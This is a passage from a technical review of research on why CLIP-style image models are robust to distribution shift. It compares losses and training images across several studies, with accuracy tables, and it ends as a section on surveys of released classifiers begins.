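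Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the loss more strictly. They replaced each Flickr text with a sentence such as "a photo of a payphone", so the contrastive network received the same information as the label-trained one. Its ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the label-trained network's 48.7%. Yet it scored lower on every shifted set, with 17.4% against 21.5% on ImageNet-R and 7.5% against 10.8% on sketches. The different training settings could explain some of the gap, but the contrastive loss gave no advantage on these shifted sets.

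A weak text encoder, trained on only half a million texts, could also have held back the caption-trained network. Fang and colleagues therefore started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3% with the text encoder frozen, but effective robustness did not improve.

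All these networks are small and inaccurate, even by the standards of 2022. An accuracy of 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch leaves little room to see a difference between losses. ImageNet-V2 is more informative. OpenAI's CLIP roughly halves the usual drop in accuracy there, and the same advantage would have put the caption-trained network at about 28% instead of 24.0%. The experiment could therefore have detected a benefit as large as CLIP's, if captions produced one at this scale.

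It is less certain that they would do so at a larger scale. OpenAI's training set is more than 800 times as large as ImageNet-Captions, which contains only photographs chosen as examples of ImageNet classes. Captions might help only when the images are more varied. The theory of Xue and colleagues also requires captions that mention enough of the background, and Flickr texts for 999 classes of objects may rarely mention that much. The result is therefore evidence against a general benefit of captions, but it does not refute the theory.

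### YFCC-15M without a language model

YFCC-15M, the set of about 15 million Flickr photographs with English text, is better suited to testing for such an effect because CLIP models trained on it do have some effective robustness. Fang and colleagues asked whether a network could reach the same robustness on these images while using almost no language.

Fang and colleagues first trained a ViT-B/16 on the YFCC-15M images alone, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares augmented views of photographs. They then searched the photographs' titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. If the text contained exactly one class, they gave the photograph that label; otherwise they discarded the photograph. This left 1,694,125 labelled images, 11.4% of the total, on which they fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier.

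The labels were crude. The largest class had 280,351 images and the smallest had one, and 47 ImageNet classes had none. In trials with a simpler version of the matching, accuracy fell from 32.1% after one pass through the images to 27.1% after five, probably because the network began to learn the wrong labels. The final classifier nevertheless came close to a CLIP model with the same architecture:

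| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuning on matched labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Accuracy under shift is 53% of ImageNet accuracy in both rows. Neither network was trained on ImageNet's training set, and the second did not use a text encoder. So a network trained on the YFCC-15M images can match CLIP's effective robustness without CLIP's contrastive loss on full captions.

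This comparison is less controlled than the one with ImageNet-Captions because it changes several things at once. The second network had two stages of training instead of one, and SimCLR's augmentations could contribute to its robustness. Fang and colleagues also trained on the matched labels without SimCLR, but that network reached at most 5.7% on ImageNet, which is too low for a useful comparison. The captions also still supplied the labels, so the experiment removed the wording of the captions but kept the class names, which are insufficient according to the theory of Xue and colleagues.

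The near tie in accuracy between CLIP and SimCLR depends on the version of CLIP. In *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained several variants with the same settings on a different selection of 15 million YFCC images. A ViT-B/32 trained with the plain CLIP loss reached 32.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A combined loss that also matches augmented views of an image, and individual patches with individual words, raised this to 45.0%. That 12.2-point difference is much larger than the 2.2 points between CLIP and SimCLR. Cui and colleagues did not measure robustness. They also found that, with the plain CLIP loss, a three-layer text encoder did slightly better than the standard 12-layer one (34.2% against 32.8%), so a deeper text encoder did not help at this scale.

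### Prompts, other contrastive losses and what remains

Fang and colleagues tested a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred combinations of class names, synonyms and prompt templates, including templates of random words. Effective robustness rose only where accuracy fell, so the prompts do not explain CLIP's advantage.

They tested the contrastive loss using networks pretrained with SimCLRv2, SwAV and SimSiam on ImageNet without captions. These methods compare images in quite different ways, but all the networks had little or no effective robustness.

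After ruling out the other possible causes, Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the distribution of its training images. In their view, captions help only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled. This elimination works if each cause acts alone, but it is weaker against a combination of causes, such as detailed captions on very varied images at the scale of OpenAI's data. The YFCC-15M experiment tests part of that combination, at a few percent of the scale. Runs that change the images and keep the loss fixed give more direct evidence for their claim about the image distribution.

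### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more closely matched comparison between a loss that uses captions and one that does not. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images from DataComp, using a ViT-B/16, the same optimizer and learning rate, and 20 passes through the images for both. Only CLIP received the captions.

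DINO uses self-distillation rather than masked image modelling, so the experiment tests what captions add to a network's features and provides no evidence about MAE or BEiT.

Liu and colleagues froze both networks and trained linear probes on several datasets:

| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
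| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs for CIFAR-10) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Stanford Cars (models of car) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (species of bird) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers (species of flower) | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The two networks nearly tie on ImageNet and lose almost the same amount on ImageNet-V2, 12.8 points for CLIP and 12.9 for DINO. Liu and colleagues see this as agreeing with Fang and colleagues. The support is weaker than it seems, because Radford and colleagues found that linear probing already removes most of CLIP's effective robustness. In Liu's tests of the officially released networks, OpenAI's CLIP and the original DINO both lose 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, although CLIP had 400 million training images and DINO had 1.28 million. Since even OpenAI's CLIP has no advantage in this test, the test can't show whether captions improve zero-shot robustness. ImageNet-V2 is also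 the mildest of the common shifts, with no drawings or unusual viewpoints.

The two encoders learned different features even though they were trained on the same images. CLIP's probe is 20.6 points more accurate than DINO's at telling car models apart. A plausible reason is that web captions often name the make and model, while nothing in DINO's training singles out that information. ImageNet barely tests this ability because it mostly sorts cars into broad types. CLIP is not better at every fine distinction, since DINO's probe is two points more accurate on flowers.

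To see how the networks organize images, Liu and colleagues searched the training set for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that were close in CLIP's encoder tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written text, even when the style differed, while those that were close in DINO tended to share colours and visual style.

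Selected examples can mislead, so Liu and colleagues also measured average feature similarity on two small sets of simple images. For pictures of different letters and digits, the average was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP's features separated the characters more. For patterns such as grids, dots and checks, the averages were 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. Liu and colleagues interpret this second result as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure, but a difference of 0.019 is weak evidence. The result for letters and digits is more convincing, and it fits an experiment in which they connected each frozen encoder to a language model and asked questions about images. The model answered 47.5% of questions about written text correctly with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO, while scores in the other categories differed by no more than about 0.3 points.

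How much of a feature shows up in test results also depends on the network that processes it. When Liu and colleagues switched the language model to Qwen2-7B, the gap on written text shrank from 7.5 to 3.8 points, and CLIP went from level to 3.9 points ahead on general questions.

Two encoders can therefore have equal accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but different features. Their ImageNet probes may still rely on the same cues, because a linear classifier can ignore the features on which the encoders differ. Determining whether the probes use the same cues requires tests that remove or alter a cue, because similarities between images are not enough.

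### MAE, labels and hashtags

Fang and colleagues cover masked modelling only briefly, in an appendix that compares MAE models with the contrastive methods pretrained on ImageNet. MAE had higher effective robustness than the contrastive methods but far lower than CLIP, and they do not determine why.

A much larger comparison came a year later. Singh, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining*, trained networks on three billion Instagram images in three ways: with MAE, with hashtags as labels, and with MAE followed by hashtags. For the hashtags, they used an automatic procedure that maps each tag to a WordNet entry, which gave about 28,000 classes. An image can have several. If $y_c$ is 1 for every class $c$ that applies to the image and 0 otherwise, and $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, the loss is

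$$L_{\text{hashtag}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{y_c}{\sum_{c'} y_{c'}} \log p_c$$

Training on hashtags uses the supervised loss with noisy labels. For an image with two hashtags, the loss is lowest when the network gives each a probability of one half. As in CLIP-style pretraining, the supervision comes from what people wrote about their pictures, but there is no text encoder or contrastive loss.

Singh and colleagues repeated the three runs on ImageNet-21K, with its human-assigned labels in place of hashtags. That makes a direct comparison of supervised pretraining and masked image modelling on the same images. The accuracies on ImageNet for a ViT-L, as Singh and colleagues list them, are:

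| Pretraining images | Training | Fine-tuned | Linear-probed | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 3 billion | MAE | 87.2% | 65.1% | 46.3% |
| Instagram, 3 billion | hashtags | 87.6% | 84.9% | 77.2% |
| Instagram, 3 billion | MAE, then hashtags | 88.8% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | MAE | 86.9% | 68.8% | 41.7% |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | labels | 84.9% | 81.3% | 69.8% |
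| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | MAE, then labels | 87.1% | 84.7% | 72.7% |

For the zero-shot column, Singh and colleagues froze each image encoder and trained a text encoder to match captions to its output, so the scores depend on how well text can be aligned with the frozen features.

On Instagram images, MAE scores 19.8 points lower than hashtag supervision with a linear probe, but only 0.4 lower after fine-tuning. On ImageNet-21K, it scores 12.5 points lower than label supervision with a linear probe, but 2.0 higher after fine-tuning. As observed earlier, MAE's features are hard for a linear classifier to use. This holds even when the images are the same, and pretraining on three billion images did not fix it. Which loss gives the better fine-tuned classifier depends on the images. Singh and colleagues chose a different fine-tuning optimizer for MAE, which is fairer than using the same settings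 for networks with such different features.

MAE followed by hashtag training gives the highest accuracy in all three columns and on both datasets. The benefit of starting with MAE remained after four passes through the Instagram data, or 20 billion images seen, so hashtag training doesn't simply overwrite what MAE learned. The benefit was about the same when the MAE stage used only ImageNet-1K, which rules out extra exposure to Instagram images as the explanation.

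Object detection gives some idea of what each loss contributes. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the Instagram networks to find and name objects in LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 categories, and divided the mistakes by type. Each number below is the score, in points of average precision, that the detector lost to one type of error:

| Pretraining | Wrong class | Wrong position | Missed object |
|---|---|---|---|
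| MAE | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Hashtags | 11.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| MAE, then hashtags | 11.7 | 5.6 | 11.5 |

MAE was better at finding objects, especially small ones, and hashtag training was better at naming them. Singh and colleagues suggest that MAE has to account for the whole image, whereas a network can predict hashtags from one or two prominent objects. They did not test this explanation separately, but it agrees with the theory that reconstruction keeps information whether or not it identifies a class. The networks differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but they evidently carry different information about where objects are.

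Singh and colleagues report results on shifted test sets only for the combined training, not for MAE alone, so the evidence on distribution shift is more limited. The nearest comparison is with SWAG, an earlier ViT-H trained on hashtags from a slightly larger version of the Instagram data. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SWAG scores 88.6% on ImageNet, 81.1% on ImageNet-V2 and 69.5% on ObjectNet. The ViT-H trained with MAE and then hashtags scores 89.3%, 82.3% and 72.6%. Its advantage is 3.1 points on ObjectNet but 0.7 on ImageNet, which suggests that the MAE stage may help with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Some of the ObjectNet gain would follow from the higher ImageNet accuracy alone, but one can't say how much without a baseline relating the two accuracies for these models. The combined network also had an additional stage of training, which could explain part of the gain.

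### Three losses on two billion web images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, come closest to comparing all the main alternatives to labels at web scale. They trained CLIP, MAE and DINOv2 on the same two billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of OpenAI's data collection, using each image once. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, is partly a masked method because it also predicts the teacher's features at masked patches. The networks had one to seven billion parameters, though the largest MAE network had five billion. Images and network sizes were otherwise matched, but batch sizes and learning rates followed each method's own recipe.

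Fan and colleagues compared the three mainly by question answering. They froze each image encoder, connected it to the same language model and trained that model to answer questions about images. The 16 tests fall into four groups, and averaging the scores in each group gives these results at five billion parameters:

| Loss | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Visual detail and space | Average |
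|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.7 | 47.6 | 34.9 | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| MAE | 70.5 | 46.2 | 32.7 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
| DINOv2 | 74.5 | 46.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 52.8 |

The averages are within 1.3 points of one another, but the losses have different strengths. CLIP is best at reading text and worst at questions about the position, number and depth of objects. MAE ranks between CLIP and DINOv2 on both. It reads text better than DINOv2 even though neither received any captions. One possible reason is that a network must encode details such as letters to reconstruct an image, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

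The ranking also changes with model size. At one billion parameters, CLIP leads with an average of 52.3, against 49.2 for MAE and 49.0 for DINOv2. The image-only methods improve in larger networks while CLIP hardly does, and at seven billion parameters DINOv2 leads CLIP by 53.9 to 53.0. Liu and colleagues used a network of 86 million parameters, so the differences they found between CLIP and DINO may not be the same in larger ones.

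This evidence is indirect for ImageNet classifiers, because a trained language model can extract features that a linear probe would miss, and answering questions is a different task from sorting images into 1,000 classes. Linear probes on Fan's DINOv2 networks reached 84.7% on ImageNet at one billion parameters and 86.0% at seven billion, so training on web images without captions or labels can produce strong ImageNet features. The released MetaCLIP ViT-G, which is smaller than the seven-billion-parameter network but saw more images, scores 86.4%. These similar accuracies again don't show which features each network relies on.

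Fan and colleagues also asked how a network trained without captions could learn features that suit a language model. They compared how each DINOv2 network arranges images with how a separate language model arranges their captions. The two arrangements became more similar with more training images and, to a lesser degree, with larger networks. Some of the structure that researchers credit to captions may therefore be present in the images themselves.

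The choice of training images had its clearest effect on reading. With two billion parameters each, DINOv2 scored 26.8 on text and charts and CLIP scored 36.1, a gap that could be attributed to CLIP's training on language. Fan and colleagues then trained DINOv2 only on the 1.3% of the images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeating them until the network had again seen two billion images. Its score rose to 40.4, a gain of 13.6 points, which was larger than the original 9.3-point gap with CLIP.

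## Training runs that keep the loss and change the images

Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training images, but they do not identify which property of that distribution matters. CLIP's images differ from ImageNet's in number, in the styles and classes they cover, and in how closely they resemble the test images. The labels or captions also differ in quality. Researchers can separate the effects of some of these properties by training the same kind of network with the same loss on different images.

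### Six sources of web images

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six collections of image-text pairs. Five had about 10 to 15 million pairs: YFCC-15M from Flickr, RedCaps from Reddit, a set from the stock-image site Shutterstock, and LAION and Conceptual Captions from general web pages. The sixth, WIT, had five million pairs from Wikipedia.

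Zero-shot classifiers trained on the six collections had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but on the other shifts their robustness differed, and the best collection depended on the shift. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R.

Training on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION gave effective robustness between the levels from training on each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same result, so the additional images did not make up for the robustness lost by mixing in the weaker source.

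Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a linear model of two classes. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the directions that separate them in two test sets with signal-to-noise ratios $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. With many images and many dimensions, the accuracies are

$$\text{acc}_1=\Phi\big(c\,\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\big),\qquad \text{acc}_2=\Phi\big(c\,\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\big)$$

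where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $c$ depends on the number of training images, their noise and the training algorithm. It is the same in both formulas, so it cancels out of the ratio

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)}=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

More images of the same kind raise both accuracies but leave this ratio unchanged, as Taori and colleagues had observed in real networks.

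Suppose the two test sets, one of photographs and one of sketches, are equally noisy. One source of training images has a cosine of 0.8 with the photographs and 0.4 with the sketches, and another has 0.7 and 0.6. Dividing the sketch cosine by the photograph cosine gives ratios of 0.50 and 0.86. Among classifiers with 84% accuracy on photographs, one trained on the first source would get 69% of the sketches right and one trained on the second would get 80%. An equal mixture averages the two training directions, which gives a ratio of $(0.4+0.6)/(0.8+0.7)=0.67$ and an accuracy of 75% on sketches.

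Under the same model, filtering can help because training on pairs that a more robust network scores highly moves the training direction towards that network's own. This may be why models trained on LAION, which its compilers filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, are about as robust as OpenAI's. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the unfiltered pairs would be less robust.

### Removing images that resemble the test set

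In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined whether CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on nearly the same sketches. They found that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognized 69% of the sketches that had an almost exact copy in its training data and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

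This correlation does not show that the copies cause the success, because common objects may be both easier to recognize and more often drawn. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and trained again:

1. They reduced LAION-400M to about 200 million images by dropping duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images with captions such as "a photo of a payphone".
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measuring similarity by the cosine between the features of an existing CLIP model.
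3. They removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that.
4. They trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on the remaining images.

After the removal, the web images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's own training images. The zero-shot accuracies were:

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
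|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would recognize about 14% of the sketches, so CLIP still led by roughly 30 points. They conclude that close matches contribute to CLIP's robustness but do not explain most of it.

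### Training on photographs alone

The removed sketches were only a small part of the sketches in LAION. Mayilvahanan's group noted this limit at the time and said that a fair test would need a classifier to find every image in a given style. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such classifiers for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings, counted as renditions. The group trained the classifiers on these labels and kept only the images they could classify with an estimated precision of 98%, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

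They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images and measured zero-shot accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images in the wrong style:

| Training images | Average on photographs | Average on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

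Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.7 points. On most rendition test sets, models trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION images. That proportion hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so collecting more photographs is unlikely to close the gap.

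CLIP models trained only on natural images were less robust to renditions, but on the photographs in ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet they had the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION images. Drawings and paintings in the training data therefore cannot explain CLIP's robustness to new photographs and unusual viewpoints.

Most of CLIP's accuracy on sketches survived in the 2023 experiment and disappeared in the 2024 one, but the results are compatible because the experiments removed different images. For a test sketch of a dog, the 2023 procedure removed the LAION images that resembled it most, many of them probably sketches of dogs. Less similar dog sketches remained, as did sketches of cats and horses. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the 2023 training set, at least 6.4% of its images were still renditions, compared with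 at least 7.9% before the removal and 0.4% in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on sketches evidently depends on training with many images in a similar style, rather than on close copies of the test sketches.

The best ratio of renditions to photographs is less clear. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give it as 1:3 to 1:1 in one place and as 1:1 to 3:1 in another. But they find that a few renditions improve accuracy on renditions more than many more photographs do.

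### Sketches of a class seen only in photographs

If CLIP trains on sketches of cats and on photographs of both cats and dogs, it might be able to recognize a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested such combinations in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They used DomainNet, which shows the same classes of object as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They trained every CLIP model on photographs of all the classes, mostly from ImageNet-Captions, and varied which other images it received while keeping the datasets similar in size.

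The test images were sketches of a fixed group of classes. The zero-shot classifier could choose among all DomainNet classes:

| Training images in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| none | 19.5% |
| sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
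| four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| four other styles and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3% |

Training on a mix of clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the mix contained no sketches. Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a shortcut. If all its training sketches show cats, horses and other classes on the list of answers, it can learn that a sketch always belongs to one of those classes, and then call a sketched dog a cat.

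They tested this by replacing the sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points with photographs alone and by 8.8 points with the other styles. The new sketches came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so their content could account for part of the gain. Even so, the network had learned something about sketches that it could apply to classes it had seen only in other styles. Reaching the best result, another 7.4 points higher, required sketches of the tested classes.

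This may also explain the 2023 pruning experiment. After the removal, LAION still contained sketches of many objects and images in many other styles. Kempf and colleagues propose that CLIP could combine these with photographs of the missing objects, though they have not tested this at LAION's scale.

A CLIP model trained on all the other styles, plus doodles of some classes, recognized 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes. Removing the style's name from the captions did not help.

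Supervised classifiers trained on the same mixtures also became more robust as the styles became more varied, but they remained less robust than CLIP. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions give CLIP this advantage, which agrees with the theory of Xue and colleagues. Fang and colleagues found no such benefit on ImageNet-Captions. Kempf and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence that richer captions help, because the DomainNet images had no captions and were paired with template sentences such as "an image of a dog".

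### Which pretraining images matter after fine-tuning

All these CLIP results concern zero-shot classifiers. *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, by Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues, studies how much the choice of pretraining images still matters after fine-tuning. They used ImageNet and six web datasets for pretraining, with supervised learning, CLIP and SimCLR as the methods. They trained more than 4,000 networks, most of them ResNet-50s, and fine-tuned them for nine target tasks.

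With 1 to 20 labelled images per class, the choice of pretraining images made a noticeable difference. Shutterstock and LAION usually did best and WIT worst, but the best source depended on the task. RedCaps did best on cat and dog breeds, and "cat" and "dog" are among the most common words in its captions. Shutterstock did best on textures, and its captions often contain "pattern" and "texture". They also often contain "illustration", which may be why Nguyen and colleagues found Shutterstock strongest on sketches.

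With all the labelled images for a task, most of the differences shrank. Entezari and colleagues report these accuracies for CLIP models from six pretraining datasets:

| Target task | No pretraining | Worst pretraining dataset | Best pretraining dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images of 100 classes) | 72.8% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| Textures | 44.6% | 61.1% | 68.6% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 68.0% | 83.2% | 87.8% |
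| Animals in camera traps | 89.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Average of nine tasks | 65.7% | 79.5% | 82.4% |

Even the worst pretraining dataset added 13.8 points on average, and the best added another 2.9. The gap remained large for textures and pets, which have few labelled images. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, more than twice as many as CIFAR-100, so the pretraining images may matter little for the accuracy of a fine-tuned ImageNet classifier. However, Entezari and colleagues did not fine-tune on ImageNet, and similar accuracy does not imply similar features. They also selected the fine-tuning settings by accuracy on the test images, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

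With SimCLR, differences between datasets were also large at first and small after fine-tuning on many images. SimCLR usually gave better results than CLIP when labelled images were scarce, but again the difference became small when there were more.

Entezari and colleagues also estimated how much unlabelled web data can replace ImageNet's careful labels. A CLIP model trained on one million LAION pairs did only as well as one trained on half as many ImageNet photographs with their Flickr texts. To match supervised ImageNet pretraining, CLIP needed very different amounts of LAION data for different tasks:

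- On CIFAR-100, 15 times as many images were enough to do better.
- On textures and on DomainNet's photographs and clip art, it took about 2,000 times as many, or two billion.
- On pets and on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, two billion were still not enough.

ImageNet has many classes of dog, which probably explains its lead on pets. The figure of 2,000 is therefore not a general ratio of web images to labels. It also combines the effects of data, architecture and loss, because the model trained on the two billion images was a ViT-B/32 instead of a ResNet-50 and used a different loss.

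### Quantity, labels and diversity

A fine-tuned classifier that is accurate on its target task may not be robust. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied robustness in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* using iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 training photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras. The shifted test images come from cameras in new places. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet greatly improves effective robustness on this task compared with training from scratch. To find out why, Ramanujan and colleagues changed one property of the pretraining images at a time.

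Reducing the number of images lowered robustness the most. Pretraining on 25,000 ImageNet photographs still gave a clear benefit over no pretraining, but 5,000 gave none. Coarser labels had a smaller effect. Merging the 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered robustness slightly, and pretraining with only five classes was still much better than no pretraining.

The variety of the pretraining images had little effect on effective robustness. With the total held at 60,000 images, using a quarter as many classes with four times as many images in each made no difference. Drawing each broad class from four narrower classes instead of twelve made no difference either. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though the target task contains only animals.

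The images had to look reasonably natural. Artificial fractal patterns helped much less than the same number of photographs. Images generated by Stable Diffusion were as useful as photographs at 150,000 images, but slightly less useful at one million.

Ramanujan and colleagues varied the pretraining data and kept the final task the same, so their finding that quantity matters need not contradict the finding of Taori and colleagues that more images of the same kind do not improve effective robustness. Taori and colleagues varied the images on which a classifier learned its final task.

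The disagreement with Kempf and colleagues about variety has a similar explanation. Kempf's experiments varied the style of the images and tested on an unseen style, while Ramanujan's varied the objects in photographs and tested on photographs from a new camera location. Ramanujan's result is therefore weak evidence about sketches.

Fine-tuned CLIP models had about the same effective robustness on iWildCam as models pretrained on ImageNet, whether their pretraining pairs came from YFCC, LAION or OpenAI's collection. Differences between web sources in zero-shot tests may therefore disappear after fine-tuning on the target task. But iWildCam is only one distribution shift, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that on a satellite-image task, pretraining did not make fine-tuned models more robust.

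### How much masked modelling depends on its images

None of these experiments used masked image modelling. The best evidence for that method comes from Singh and colleagues, who pretrained MAE on ImageNet-21K and on Instagram. The Instagram collection has about 200 times as many images, with quite different content, but switching to it raised MAE's fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.3 points. Supervised pretraining gained 2.7 points from the switch, although hashtags also replaced the human labels.

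MAE's fine-tuned accuracy thus depends little on the number and source of its pretraining images, at least in this range and for this size of network. Its features did change, since linear-probe accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the Instagram images and zero-shot accuracy was 4.6 points higher. It is still unknown whether the choice of images affects the robustness of networks trained with MAE alone.

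The comparison between losses is clearer for contrastive methods. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compares SimCLR and CLIP on growing subsets of Conceptual Captions. As the subsets grew from 100,000 to two million web images, accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 67.7% to 84.8% with CLIP but fell slightly with SimCLR, from 70.7% to 69.0%.

The content of the pretraining images can matter even when their number does not. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) reports that SimCLR features gave better linear probes when the pretraining images came from the same domain as the target task, and that adding images from other domains did not always make the features more general. Fan and colleagues improved DINOv2's ability to read text by training it on images that contain text. A masked model might also gain particular abilities from certain images without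 much change in its ImageNet accuracy.

### ImageNet as the reference

Many of the robustness claims compare accuracy under shift with accuracy on ImageNet. This favours CLIP, because ImageNet-trained models learn from images collected in the same way as the ImageNet test set. That gives them an advantage over CLIP on the test set, which they lose under shift. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of 2.67% of the ImageNet test images in ImageNet's training set, but of only 0.14% in LAION-400M. For ImageNet-Sketch, LAION-400M contained far more near duplicates than ImageNet's training set did.

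In the 2023 pruning experiment, adding ImageNet's training images to LAION's 200 million raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R barely changed, from 72.6% to 72.9%, and accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 44.8% to 44.0%. Effective robustness therefore fell, although the network recognized the shifted images about as well as before.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi and colleagues (2023) used accuracy on YFCC images instead of ImageNet as the reference, and CLIP's advantage largely disappeared. However, a YFCC reference favours ImageNet-trained models in the same way that an ImageNet reference favours CLIP.

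The criticism weakens the claim that CLIP generalizes better in some absolute sense. Part of its effective robustness, including the 6 points on ImageNet-V2 and the 30 points on sketches after pruning, may come from the advantage that ImageNet-trained models have on ImageNet itself. The criticism could also affect Nguyen and colleagues' ranking of web sources. YFCC and much of ImageNet come from Flickr, so a model trained on YFCC may have a similar advantage on the reference set and therefore appear less robust.

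Comparisons that do not need a baseline are unaffected. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs stayed nearly the same. Kempf and colleagues tested all their models on the same sketches, so the benefit of varied styles does not depend on ImageNet as a reference. CLIP also still recognizes far more sketches than an ImageNet-trained model with equal ImageNet accuracy.

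## Surveys of released models

Most of the training runs described so far are much smaller than those behind the networks people download and use. Surveys test released networks directly, so they cover more designs and more accurate models, but the images, loss and training settings are whatever combination each developer chose.

### Three contrasts among 326 models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured 326 released ImageNet classifiers in nine ways. The measures include accuracy, size and calibration error, which is the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Three others relate to the features a classifier relies on: an out-of-domain score, object focus and shape bias.

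The out-of-domain score is the geometric mean of a classifier's accuracy on five shifted test sets, each divided by its ImageNet accuracy:

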